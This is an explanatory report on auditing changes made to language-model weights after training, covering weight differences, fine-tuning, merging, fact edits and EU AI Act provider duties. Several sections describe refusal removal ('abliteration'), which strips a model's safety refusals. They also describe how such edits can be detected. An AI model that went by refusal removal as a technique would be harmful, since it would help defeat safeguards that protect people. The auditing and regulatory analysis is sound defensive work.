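# Auditing Modifications Made to Model Weights After Training

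## What counts as editing a model's weights after training

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers (usually billions) used in those calculations. The developer sets the weights by training the model on data, then saves them in a file called a checkpoint. Anyone who has the file can change the weights. Some people do this by training the model further, and others calculate the change directly, sometimes in minutes and without any examples of the behaviour they want.

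This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can modify such models however they like and that nobody can recall copies once they spread. Governments have begun to ask developers to document their training data and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It is unclear whether this documentation would cover a change that used almost no data or compute, or whether an outsider could check such a change afterwards.

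In this report, a weight edit is any change to a model's weights after the main training, whatever the method or motive. Changes outside the model, such as switching off an external content filter, do not count because they leave the weights the same, even though they can change the behaviour a user sees.

### The weight difference

Most weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. Each matrix takes in a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text at some stage of the calculation and puts out another list. To see what an edit did, an auditor takes the checkpoint under examination, the candidate, and subtracts a trusted earlier checkpoint, the reference model. The result is the weight difference, written ΔW. Real matrices often have thousands of rows and columns, but three of each will do to show the idea:

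```
reference W        candidate W'         difference ΔW
2    0    1         2.2   0    1.1       0.2   0    0.1
1    3    0         1.4   3    0.2       0.4   0    0.2
0    1    2        -0.2   1    1.9      -0.2   0   -0.1
```

Every row of ΔW is a multiple of the list (2, 0, 1). The multipliers are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, so these two lists are enough to rebuild all nine entries. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such pairs needed to rebuild it, so ΔW has rank one. The saving is trivial here, six numbers instead of nine, but for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, one pair takes 8,192 numbers and the full matrix takes nearly 16.8 million.

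A rank-one change is also selective. Both matrices above map (0, 1, 0) to (0, 3, 1), but the reference maps (1, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 0) while the candidate maps it to (2.2, 1.4, −0.2). Inputs at right angles to (2, 0, 1) produce the same output in both matrices, and the outputs for all other inputs shift along one line. This is roughly how an editor can alter one fact or habit and leave most of the model alone.

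The size of ΔW is separate from its rank. The usual measure of size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By that measure, the ΔW above is about 12% as large as W, near the top of the range for ordinary released models. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) describes the difference in each block (a layer or some smaller part) by its size, rank and number of nonzero entries.

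Real weight differences are seldom exactly low-rank. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, each with a singular value that measures its strength. In practice, a change is called low-rank if a few of these matrices account for nearly all the total strength.

### The main kinds of edit

| Kind of edit | Data the editor needs | Computation | Usual shape of ΔW |
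|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Examples, often thousands or more | A training run, short beside the original | Nearly all entries move; a few strong directions and a long tail |
| Low-rank adapter | The same examples | Somewhat less arithmetic, much less memory | Rank capped in advance |
| Calculated fact edit | A sentence per fact, usually with stored statistics | Seconds to many hours, mostly for the statistics | About one direction per fact, in one or a few matrices |
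| Refusal removal | Contrasting prompts | No training run in the basic form | One or a few directions, across many layers |
| Merging | Other people's checkpoints | A few operations per weight | Whatever the borrowed difference looked like |
| Quantisation | None, or a sample of text | Little more than a pass over the weights in simple methods | A small error in most entries |
| Pruning | None, or a sample of text | The same | Zero except where a weight has gone |

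Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, which can be questions with answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse replies, or attempts that a program scores (reinforcement learning). Full fine-tuning can change every weight. In a typical small case, described in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights on 10,000 instructions with answers. The data came to about 1.75 million tokens (word fragments), which the model processed three times, and the run fit on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

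Researchers have disagreed about whether the resulting ΔW has high or low rank, and Altaf's measurements may explain why. If one counts every direction at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest, the update reaches 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% for pure noise. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) similarly reports that the changes to nearly all the matrices in two released instruction-following models were at or close to full rank. But the directions vary greatly in strength. The strongest one in Altaf's update holds 4.2% of the energy (the sum of the squared entries), compared with 0.6% for noise. So both descriptions are right, and the pattern held in thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion weights. Training on narrower material can concentrate the change in fewer directions. In *Behemoth* (2026), after full fine-tuning of a small model on a single fact,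 fewer than 40 of 256 possible directions could account for most of the change.

These updates can be small. Altaf compared seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found differences of 1 to 13% of the size of the weights. In OLMo 2 1B, whose training data is public, the supervised stage changed the weights by 9.8%, and the later preference and reinforcement-learning stages changed them by less than 0.5% each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run in which no weight moved by as much as a hundredth of the standard deviation of the base weights.

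Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can achieve results similar to full fine-tuning while training far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is ΔW, the change to the original. If the thin matrices have a width of 64, the main setting in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026), then ΔW has at most 64 non-zero singular values, regardless of the training data. The trainable numbers are typically 0.1 to 0.3% of the model's total, according to *SpectralLoRA* (2026). This mostly saves memory, because training still runs every example through the whole model. The editor can add ΔW to the original matrix afterwards, leaving no separate adapter for an auditor to find.

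Adapters such as LoRA change weights differently from full fine-tuning. In *What Broke & Why*, LoRA moved the weights about one-seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back bit-for-bit identical. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds strong new directions that match none in the original weight matrices.

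Fact edits change a model's weights without training them. The editor supplies a sentence such as "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore", and the method calculates the weight change that makes the model complete the sentence that way. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the edit adds a rank-one matrix to one existing weight matrix. MEMIT, a popular method for editing many facts at once, spreads the change over several layers.

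Most of MEMIT's computation happens before the edit. To avoid damaging the model's other knowledge, MEMIT needs statistics on the inputs each edited layer normally receives. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original method used 44 million internal vectors per layer, gathered from Wikipedia text, which took 36 hours on one graphics processor for a six-billion-weight model. At two operations per weight per token, just reading 44 million tokens takes nearly three times the arithmetic per weight of Altaf's whole fine-tuning run, so a "training-free" edit could still require substantial computation. But the paper also shows that about 32,000 tokens, less than 0.08% of the original number, gave nearly identical edits on the same model and took only a few seconds to process.

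Refusal removal, often known as abliteration, makes a model stop declining harmful requests while preserving most of its abilities. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, notes that altered versions appear within days of major releases. Hurtado compared one altered Qwen3 checkpoint with its proper reference and found that a single direction held practically all the energy of the weight change, ΔW, in the matrices examined. In Altaf's ordinary fine-tune, the top direction held about a twentieth. Variants that act on several directions still leave a low-rank change. However, harmless low-rank edits and edits that strengthen refusals look similar, so rank alone cannot show that a checkpoint has been abliterated. Hurtado therefore combines it with a measure of the model's internal responses.

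Merging combines the weights of existing models. In *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the difference between Meta's Llama 3 base model and its instruction-tuned version and added it to the newer Llama 3.1 base. This needs one subtraction and one addition per weight, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the 70-billion-weight version, roughly a hundred thousand times less than Altaf's run on a model 140 times smaller. The new base model scored 1.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before the addition and 92.3% after it, compared with 95.4% for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. Averaged across benchmarks, the merged model reached about 95% of the official model's performance, though on the harder MATH problems it scored 49.8% against 66.2%. The merged model differs from its new base by exactly the ΔW of Llama 3's post-training, including its long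 tail, even though nobody had trained this model to follow instructions.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Both make models cheaper to run, but they count as edits because they change what the model computes, and Casper and colleagues include both among the interventions known to impair safety. They also interfere with the evidence of other edits. Rounding the candidate matrix above to whole numbers removes the edit and restores the reference exactly. Rounding has a similar effect in practice. Most released checkpoints use a format called bf16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, and when Altaf first fine-tuned models with weights stored that way, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. In the two late stages of OLMo 2, 39% and 52% of the entries of ΔW are exactly zero. Rounding can also hide the low rank of a change by adding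 many tiny singular values.

### How much data a "dataset-free" edit uses

A dataset-free edit changes a model's weights without training on examples of the wanted behaviour. Most such edits still use some data.

A fact edit uses one sentence and, usually, a body of unrelated text. It may also involve a little training. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the original MEMIT paper, uses 25 steps of gradient optimisation to produce the target for each fact. Training a model uses the same kind of step, but here it adjusts one vector instead of the weights. Finding the targets for 10,000 facts took about six and a half hours, and inserting them took less than one. *LOKI* (2026), a recent fact-editing method, needs no background text because it works out what to protect from the model's own weights. It estimates that computing the statistics older methods draw from such text would take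 25 to 56 hours for all the layers of an eight-billion-weight model, depending on the processor. Refusal removal uses a set of contrasting prompts but needs no sample replies to imitate.

Weight generators are harder to classify. In *Parametric Skills* (2026), a second network turns a written description of a skill into a finished adapter in one pass. Training that network took plenty of data, but the person who types the description has no dataset. *LatentSkill* (2026) lists several other such systems. Merging raises the same difficulty, since the editor of the merged Llama used no data, while Meta used a great deal to produce the weight difference that went into it.

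Whether an edit is "dataset-free" depends on how far back one looks and whose data one counts. A required summary of the merged model's training content might be empty, or it might cover the history of three earlier checkpoints. Compute is also a poor guide to how much an edit changes a model's behaviour. A merge that turns a base model into a working assistant uses far less than one third of the original training compute, the criterion in EU guidance for when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider.

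### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor of an edited model may want to know which model it is, what changed, what the change does, and whether the editor followed the process they declared. Casper and colleagues explicitly treat the first two as questions of model provenance. Shang and Chen address the last, using the example of a cloud service that promises a customer an adapter of rank four or less but secretly makes a much larger change. How fully an auditor can answer these questions depends on their access.

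*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and study outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs), and grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access is separate and covers training data, code, logs and other development records. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses nearly the same scheme, but in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box access also includes the training data and pipeline. The narrower definition is better for weight edits, because anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect every number in it, yet have no records of how it was made. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers often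 have only black-box access, while internal teams may see everything.

None of these schemes gives the reference model its own level, though it may be the most important thing to have when auditing weight edits. Altaf compared the released fine-tuned checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B with the main released version of its supposed base and found a cosine of 0.00 between their weights, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. An intermediate checkpoint from a side branch matched at 0.995. The difference from the wrong base still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update, with nearly the same concentration as the real one. An auditor who uses the wrong reference model can therefore measure a plausible ΔW that doesn't correspond to any actual edit.

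A model is easiest to identify when its publisher has signed the file and the file is unaltered. Otherwise, the auditor can compare the model's weights with those of possible ancestors, or use newer methods that require only its outputs. To establish what changed, the auditor needs the model's weights and the right reference weights. Comparing the two directly shows the location, size and rank of the edit. The edited weights alone sometimes reveal part of the change. For example, Youssef and colleagues recovered the new answer in a fact edit from the edited matrix.

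An auditor has to run the model to find out how a change affects its behaviour. Outputs show this only for the prompts that somebody thought to try, but activations can help with the rest. The weight difference ΔW is a bad predictor of behaviour by itself. Altaf added random noise to a small Qwen3 base model, matching the size of its real post-training update in each matrix, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4 and 6%. The real update produced an assistant that scored 64.5%. Shang and Chen likewise acknowledge that their proofs can show that a change stayed within a limit on size or rank, but not that the resulting model is safe.

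The declared process is the hardest to check, because different processes can leave nearly the same weights. Altaf trained one model on real human-style preferences and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped at random, leaving no preference to learn. The two updates had the same size and almost the same shape, and their strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs on the real preferences with different random seeds. Altaf could tell the models apart only by their behaviour. On fresh pairs, the first picked the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is chance level. An auditor with both checkpoints and a good reference would still struggle to tell from the weights whether the preference training was genuine.

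The remaining options are development records or a cryptographic proof that a particular training process took place. Casper and colleagues judge such proofs computationally prohibitive at present for runs with billions of weights and trillions of data points. Relying on records is also difficult. They read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods, although a developer may use a method without reporting it.

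## When an edit makes someone answerable under the EU AI Act

Auditors often depend on development records. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires some people who edit models to keep these records. The duty falls on the provider, the party that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who edits another party's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is the main attempt to specify this.

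The Commission, the EU's executive body, published the guidelines on 18 July 2025. It can revise them, but its page showed no later version as of May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the reading they describe. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

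The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model also poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Providers of those models must also assess and reduce that risk.

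### Edits by the original provider

When a company edits its own model, the Commission still counts it as the same model, however large the edit. Under Section 2.2 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Everything the provider, or someone acting for it, does to the model afterwards is part of that lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

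A provider therefore has the same continuing duties whether it calculates an edit in a minute or fine-tunes for a month. For most models, the provider must document the model and respect copyright. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and mitigating that risk. If that provider shipped an update that weakened the model's refusals, it could not argue that the edit used too little compute to matter. The AI Office can also ask about such changes. In Section 5.1, the Commission warns that providers who have not signed its voluntary code of practice may face more requests for information, including about modifications over the model's whole lifecycle.

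Under the April 2025 draft, a provider's change to its own model would have created a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The final rule instead treats every version that one provider derives from one pre-training run as the same model. In its AI Act Service Desk FAQ, the European Commission explains that it found it hard to draw a good boundary between the small changes providers often make to released models and the heavier retraining they sometimes market under a new name. It adopted the single-model rule for now, which at least gives providers legal certainty.

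Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Because a later version counts as the same model, the 2027 deadline may still apply to a release with a new name in 2026. The Commission accepts this consequence, and adds that establishing whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of the training process. An outsider therefore has to establish which earlier model, if any, a release came from before working out which deadline applies.

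It can also be unclear who made an edit. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples, without ever giving them the weights. In a footnote to Section 3.2, the Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer modified the model. Here the company controls the weights, which suggests that it modified the model, although the customer chose the examples.

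### The one-third criterion for downstream modifiers

A downstream modifier is someone who modifies a general-purpose model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. Under Section 3.2, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

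The threshold rises with the size of the original model because the same fine-tuning job takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover people who edit large models but not people who make the same edit to small ones. The April draft used fixed thresholds, including 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for modifications to ordinary general-purpose models.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. These limits are usually stricter than the limit based on the model's actual compute, since a model that has passed a threshold has normally used more compute than the threshold itself. Modifiers can therefore usually work under a higher limit when the developer publishes the size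 of the training run.

For most models, a modifier who crosses the threshold takes on limited duties. They must document the modification and the data used for it, but not the history of the whole model. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier, as its new provider, must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models, including evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

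The Commission expects few modifications at present to meet the criterion for making the modifier answerable under the Act, and it describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Ordinary edits are far from meeting it, as a worked example shows.

### Counting the compute of an edit

The annex to the guidelines sets out what compute a developer should count. For a model without systemic risk, training compute means all the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. For a model with systemic risk, or to find out whether a model has systemic risk, the developer counts cumulative compute, which includes nearly everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. For instance, if the developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps only 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, training separate reward models,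 or training a parent model used in distillation does not count.

Developers may estimate the total from their hardware use or from the model's architecture, and the Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%. For large language models of the usual dense kind, Annex A.2.2 gives the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Of the six operations, about two belong to the forward pass, in which the model computes its output, and four to the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change.

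Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The result is a general-purpose model well below the threshold for systemic risk. A third of its training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Work done on the model | FLOP | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times the line |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1/500,000 |
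| Forward passes over 44 million tokens, as in the original MEMIT statistics | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1/340,000 |
| Forward passes over 51,200 tokens, to calculate an edit | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1/290 million |
| A merge with one subtraction and one addition per weight | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1/15 trillion |

When an editor fine-tunes the whole model, the modification takes 6 × P × d operations, where d is the number of new tokens. This exceeds a third of 6 × P × D only when d is more than a third of D, because the number of weights, P, cancels out. For the model above, the editor would need more than five trillion new tokens. Under the April draft, about 60 billion would have been enough.

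Edits that need only forward passes are even further from the threshold. They take about 2 × P × d operations, and a third of 6 × P × D is 2 × P × D, so to exceed the threshold the editor would have to run more text through the model than was used in all of its training. The annex leaves it unclear whether this work counts as training compute, though at this scale the answer makes no difference. Its formula covers complete passes, forward and backward, and gives no figure for forward passes alone. The passes could count because they directly contribute to a weight update, which the editor computes from them, or the right figure could be zero because no training took place.

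Adding small edits together does little to bring them to the threshold either. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines leave open whether successive modifications by the same party count together, and recommends that modifiers keep a running tally. This is sensible for a company that keeps pre-training someone else's model in stages, but someone who repeated the 10-million-token fine-tune every day would take more than 1,300 years to reach the threshold.

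### The assumption that edits involve data

The Commission justifies the criterion partly by assuming that modifications "typically involve training the model on some amount of additional data". If so, compute is a reasonable proxy for how much someone has changed a model. Modifications above the compute threshold would also have used a lot of data, so it makes sense to ask the modifier for a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

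This works for fine-tuning and continued pre-training, but it works badly for most of the other edits in the previous section, which change the weights without training them on new examples. The Commission calls fine-tuning only "one way" of modifying a model, and it names quantisation and merging when it discusses the lifecycle. So the legal idea of a modification covers edits made without a dataset, but the number meant to identify important modifications rarely picks them out.

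Compute can also be a very poor measure of how much an edit changes a model's capabilities. Cao and colleagues used a merge to turn a Llama base model into a working assistant with about two operations per weight, and it is hard to call that change in capabilities insignificant.

There is still a decent case for the compute threshold. Thousands of people modify models, and most of them cannot test for changes in generality or systemic risk, but they can calculate compute by multiplying three numbers. The Commission says in Section 2.1 that it wanted conditions that are simple to check, and concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), drawing on their compliance work, are more critical in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. They find the threshold hard for downstream companies to measure and warn that it may miss modifications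 that use little compute but substantially change a model's risks.

### Whether refusal removal is a significant change

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, runs a few hundred prompts through it, and publishes a copy that no longer declines harmful requests. The compute used is hundreds of millions of times too small to meet the criterion, but the criterion is only indicative, and the underlying rule depends on whether the change is significant.

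That rule applies to a significant change in any one of generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Developers train models to refuse some requests in order to reduce harm. If refusals do reduce harm, a copy without them is more dangerous, and the difference could be large for a model that can give real help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The Commission also borrows from the EU's general guide to product rules, which says that important changes intended to modify a product's original performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. Removing refusals is intended to make such a change. Endal and colleagues report that the scholars Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg count "jailbreaking via parameter manipulation" as a substantial modification, along with fine-tuning and distillation.

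On the other hand, removing refusals leaves most of the model's abilities unchanged. The knowledge behind a harmful answer was already in the weights, and the edit only makes it easier to get out. The Commission's guidelines support this view. Under Section 2.3.3, a provider cannot avoid classification as a provider of a model with systemic risk by pointing to its safety measures, because the model poses the risk even with those measures in place. By the same reasoning, removing safety measures may not create systemic risk.

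That argument goes too far. Classification is yes-or-no, but a significant change in risk is a matter of degree, so a model can pose systemic risk before an edit and much more of it afterwards. The same section also allows providers to count safeguards towards their duty to mitigate systemic risk, which would make no sense if safeguards did nothing to reduce it.

The notification rules give the modifier a better argument. In a footnote to Section 2.3.2, the Commission says that the duty to notify it of a model with systemic risk currently has only two triggers, both compute thresholds. The notice should state the amount of compute that triggered the duty, to two significant figures. Someone who became a provider by removing refusals would apparently have to report about 8.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which meets neither threshold. The Commission seems to have written the procedure without small edits in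 mind.

The Commission's summaries differ on how firm the criterion is. In its general FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Read literally, this means that refusal removal never makes anyone a provider. But the Service Desk FAQ follows the guidelines in calling the one-third threshold an indicative criterion, and even the general FAQ says elsewhere that each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines' wording should carry more weight because theirs is the content the Commission formally approved, but a modifier under investigation would quote the general FAQ.

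Removing refusals from the 8-billion-weight model in the example probably does not make the editor answerable under the Act. The Act does not presume that this model poses systemic risk, so the editor would be answerable only if the edit changed the model's generality or capabilities, and a clean removal of refusals changes neither very much. It is unclear whether the same edit to an open-weight model above 10²⁵ FLOP would make the editor answerable. The rule in Section 3.2 is broad enough for the Commission to call the change significant, but the criterion, the notification procedure and the FAQ all suggest that the Commission did not plan to apply it that way.

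### Who answers for an edit below the line

Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines directly settle who is responsible for an edited model when the editor is not a provider. It infers that the original provider remains responsible, and suggests an exception for someone who markets the modified model under their own name or trademark. On this reading, the original provider could have to document changes it never made, even though the Act does not require modifiers to tell it about them. Orrick therefore advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences.

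The lifecycle rule makes this inference doubtful, because it covers only development by the provider or on its behalf, not changes by a stranger who downloads the weights. But for models with systemic risk, another argument leads to much the same result. The Commission justifies holding those who make large modifications responsible by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will alter the risk. This implies that a provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Copies with refusals removed appear so soon after major releases that a developer that publishes weights can hardly claim to be surprised by them. It would have to consider those copies in its risk assessment before release, but would not have to track each one afterwards.

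Contracts offer less help with open-weight models. Providers of such models are exempt from some documentation duties if the licence is free and open-source, which the Commission takes to mean that anyone may modify the model without restriction. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms that limit use in dangerous applications or domains. A ban on removing refusals would restrict modification instead of use, so the provider might lose the exemption. Providers of models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, so they could include the ban more safely, although it could be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders.

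The Act may not apply to those uploaders in any case. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which under the definition quoted in Section 3.1 means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away a modified model can meet that definition, but a hobbyist who posts one under a pseudonym may not, even if the edit is significant. The site that hosts the file doesn't become the provider either, because when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the Commission treats the developer as the provider.

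### Whether a merge inherits the other model's compute

Merging two models takes almost no computation, but both sets of weights came from other people's training runs. Under Annex A.1, if a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, or by starting from existing ones, the new model's cumulative training compute includes the compute used to train those weights.

The rule makes sense for the systemic-risk threshold. Without it, a developer could train two models separately with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, merge them, and claim that the result had used almost no compute. With the rule, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes systemic risk. Distillation is treated more leniently, since the compute that trained the parent model does not count.

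It is less clear whether the rule also applies to the one-third criterion, which concerns the compute "used for the modification". Say that someone merges the 8-billion-weight model with another model of the same size and training. There are at least three ways to count:

- Only the merge itself counts, which is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.
- All the training of the second model counts, which is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the line.
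- Only the training that the second model does not share with the first counts. If both are fine-tunes of the same base on 10 million tokens, this is 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The wording supports the smallest figure for models without systemic risk. The merging rule refers to cumulative compute, which the annex uses only for models with systemic risk and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk. For other models, the annex counts compute that directly contributes to updating the weights "in the model", and the second model's training updated a different set of weights. The largest figure would also make a provider of anyone who spends a few seconds averaging two fine-tunes of a popular model. The Commission can't have meant that, because it predicted that few modifications would qualify.

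But the smallest figure leaves out the training that produced the new abilities. If the purpose of counting compute is to estimate how much a model has changed, the count should include the training behind the borrowed difference, without counting again the pre-training that both models share. This is the most sensible of the three methods, although the guidelines don't state it. It would also be the hardest to audit, because someone would have to establish the ancestry of both models and find out how much compute went into each branch.

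Whether the merging rule applies to modifications matters most when the original model poses systemic risk, because the annex then measures its training compute cumulatively. Suppose the original took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the threshold at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and someone merges in an unrelated model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That person becomes a provider with the full set of duties if the rule applies, but otherwise the merge counts as a trivial edit.

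### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The Act's separate test for AI systems has no compute threshold. A system is a model plus the other parts that make it usable, such as an interface. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and others because they are safety components in regulated products. Before placing a high-risk system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data governance and human oversight.

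Under Article 3(23) of the Act, as Endal and colleagues summarise it, a modification is substantial if the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, someone who makes such a modification takes over as the provider if the system remains high-risk. The article also applies to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or gives another system a high-risk purpose.

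A tiny weight edit can meet this test. Suppose a recruiter licenses a system that ranks job applicants, then merges in another model to make it better at reading technical CVs. The merge takes a few operations per weight, and under the most natural reading of the guidelines, the recruiter doesn't become the provider of a general-purpose model. But if the merge makes the system rank women lower or become less accurate than documented, it may affect compliance. Unless the original assessment anticipated the change, the recruiter could become the provider of the system and need a new conformity assessment.

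The test is therefore a more useful starting point for an auditor than the one-third criterion. The auditor can compare the edited system's behaviour with the requirements and with the changes the provider planned for, without knowing how much compute the editor used. In its Service Desk FAQ, the European Commission says that providers should anticipate how a high-risk system will develop and address this in their risk management, so a provider that expects to make regular fact edits could assess them in advance.

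These rules do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though Mayer Brown finds it unclear how this applies to public authorities. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring system put into service in early 2027 without meeting the new requirements, until someone edits its weights enough to count as a significant design change.

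## What EU documentation records about an edit

Anyone who counts as the provider of an edited model must keep several records, and some edits appear in one record but not another. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk who have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also write a Model Report for the AI Office.

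The table shows what these records would probably contain after four kinds of edit if the editor is a provider. Few downstream modifiers use enough compute to count as providers under the one-third criterion.

| Edit | Technical documentation | Public training-content summary | Model Report (systemic risk only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Method, data, compute, new test results | The new data, sometimes only in general terms | An update if the model's abilities or tendencies change materially |
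| Merge | Parent models, probably the method, new test results | Parent models already on the EU market | An update on the same condition |
| Fact edit | Arguably the method; test results seldom change | The original model's name if a downstream modifier made the edit, otherwise probably nothing | Probably nothing for a few harmless facts |
| Refusal removal | Arguably the method; results of any refusal tests | The same as for a fact edit | An update |

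### Technical documentation

Article 53 requires providers to draw up technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date, including "its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum content. In its general FAQ, the European Commission summarises this as the model's architecture, its training process, the data used for training, testing and validation, the computing resources, and the energy consumption. This documentation is not public. The AI Office can request it, and national authorities request it through the AI Office.

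A fine-tune gives the provider something to add under almost every heading. The other three edits normally leave the architecture unchanged, use negligible compute and energy, and involve little or no new training data, so the provider would have something to add only about the training process and the test results. Annex XI includes training methods and the main design choices in the training process. A provider who calculated a weight change could describe it there, or could argue that there is nothing to describe because no training took place. If the provider left the change out, however, the documentation would describe a model that the provider no longer distributes, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep the documentation up to date.

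Any edit that changes a model's behaviour can show up in test results if someone repeats the right test. Removing refusals would clearly change the result of a test that counts them, but making the model name Singapore as the capital of Malaysia would hardly affect an average score over thousands of questions.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that signatories can use for this purpose. The form closely follows Annex XI but adds two fields that would help an auditor. The first is for the models from which the provider derived this one, and a merge should appear there. In the second, providers give any evidence they have of the model's authenticity, such as a hash, which is a short value calculated from a file and changes whenever the file does. Signed checkpoints use the same idea. If a provider gives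 a hash, even the smallest fact edit makes the form out of date, but an auditor can't tell from the new hash what changed.

Signatories must update the documentation when the information in it changes, including for new versions of the same model, and keep old versions of it until 10 years after the model's release. The AI Office could therefore compare the documentation from before and after an edit. It may not be able to compare the weights, because the code doesn't commit signatories to keeping old checkpoints. The code's security rules require signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them, which implies that some checkpoints will be deleted.

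### Recital 109 and "information on the modifications"

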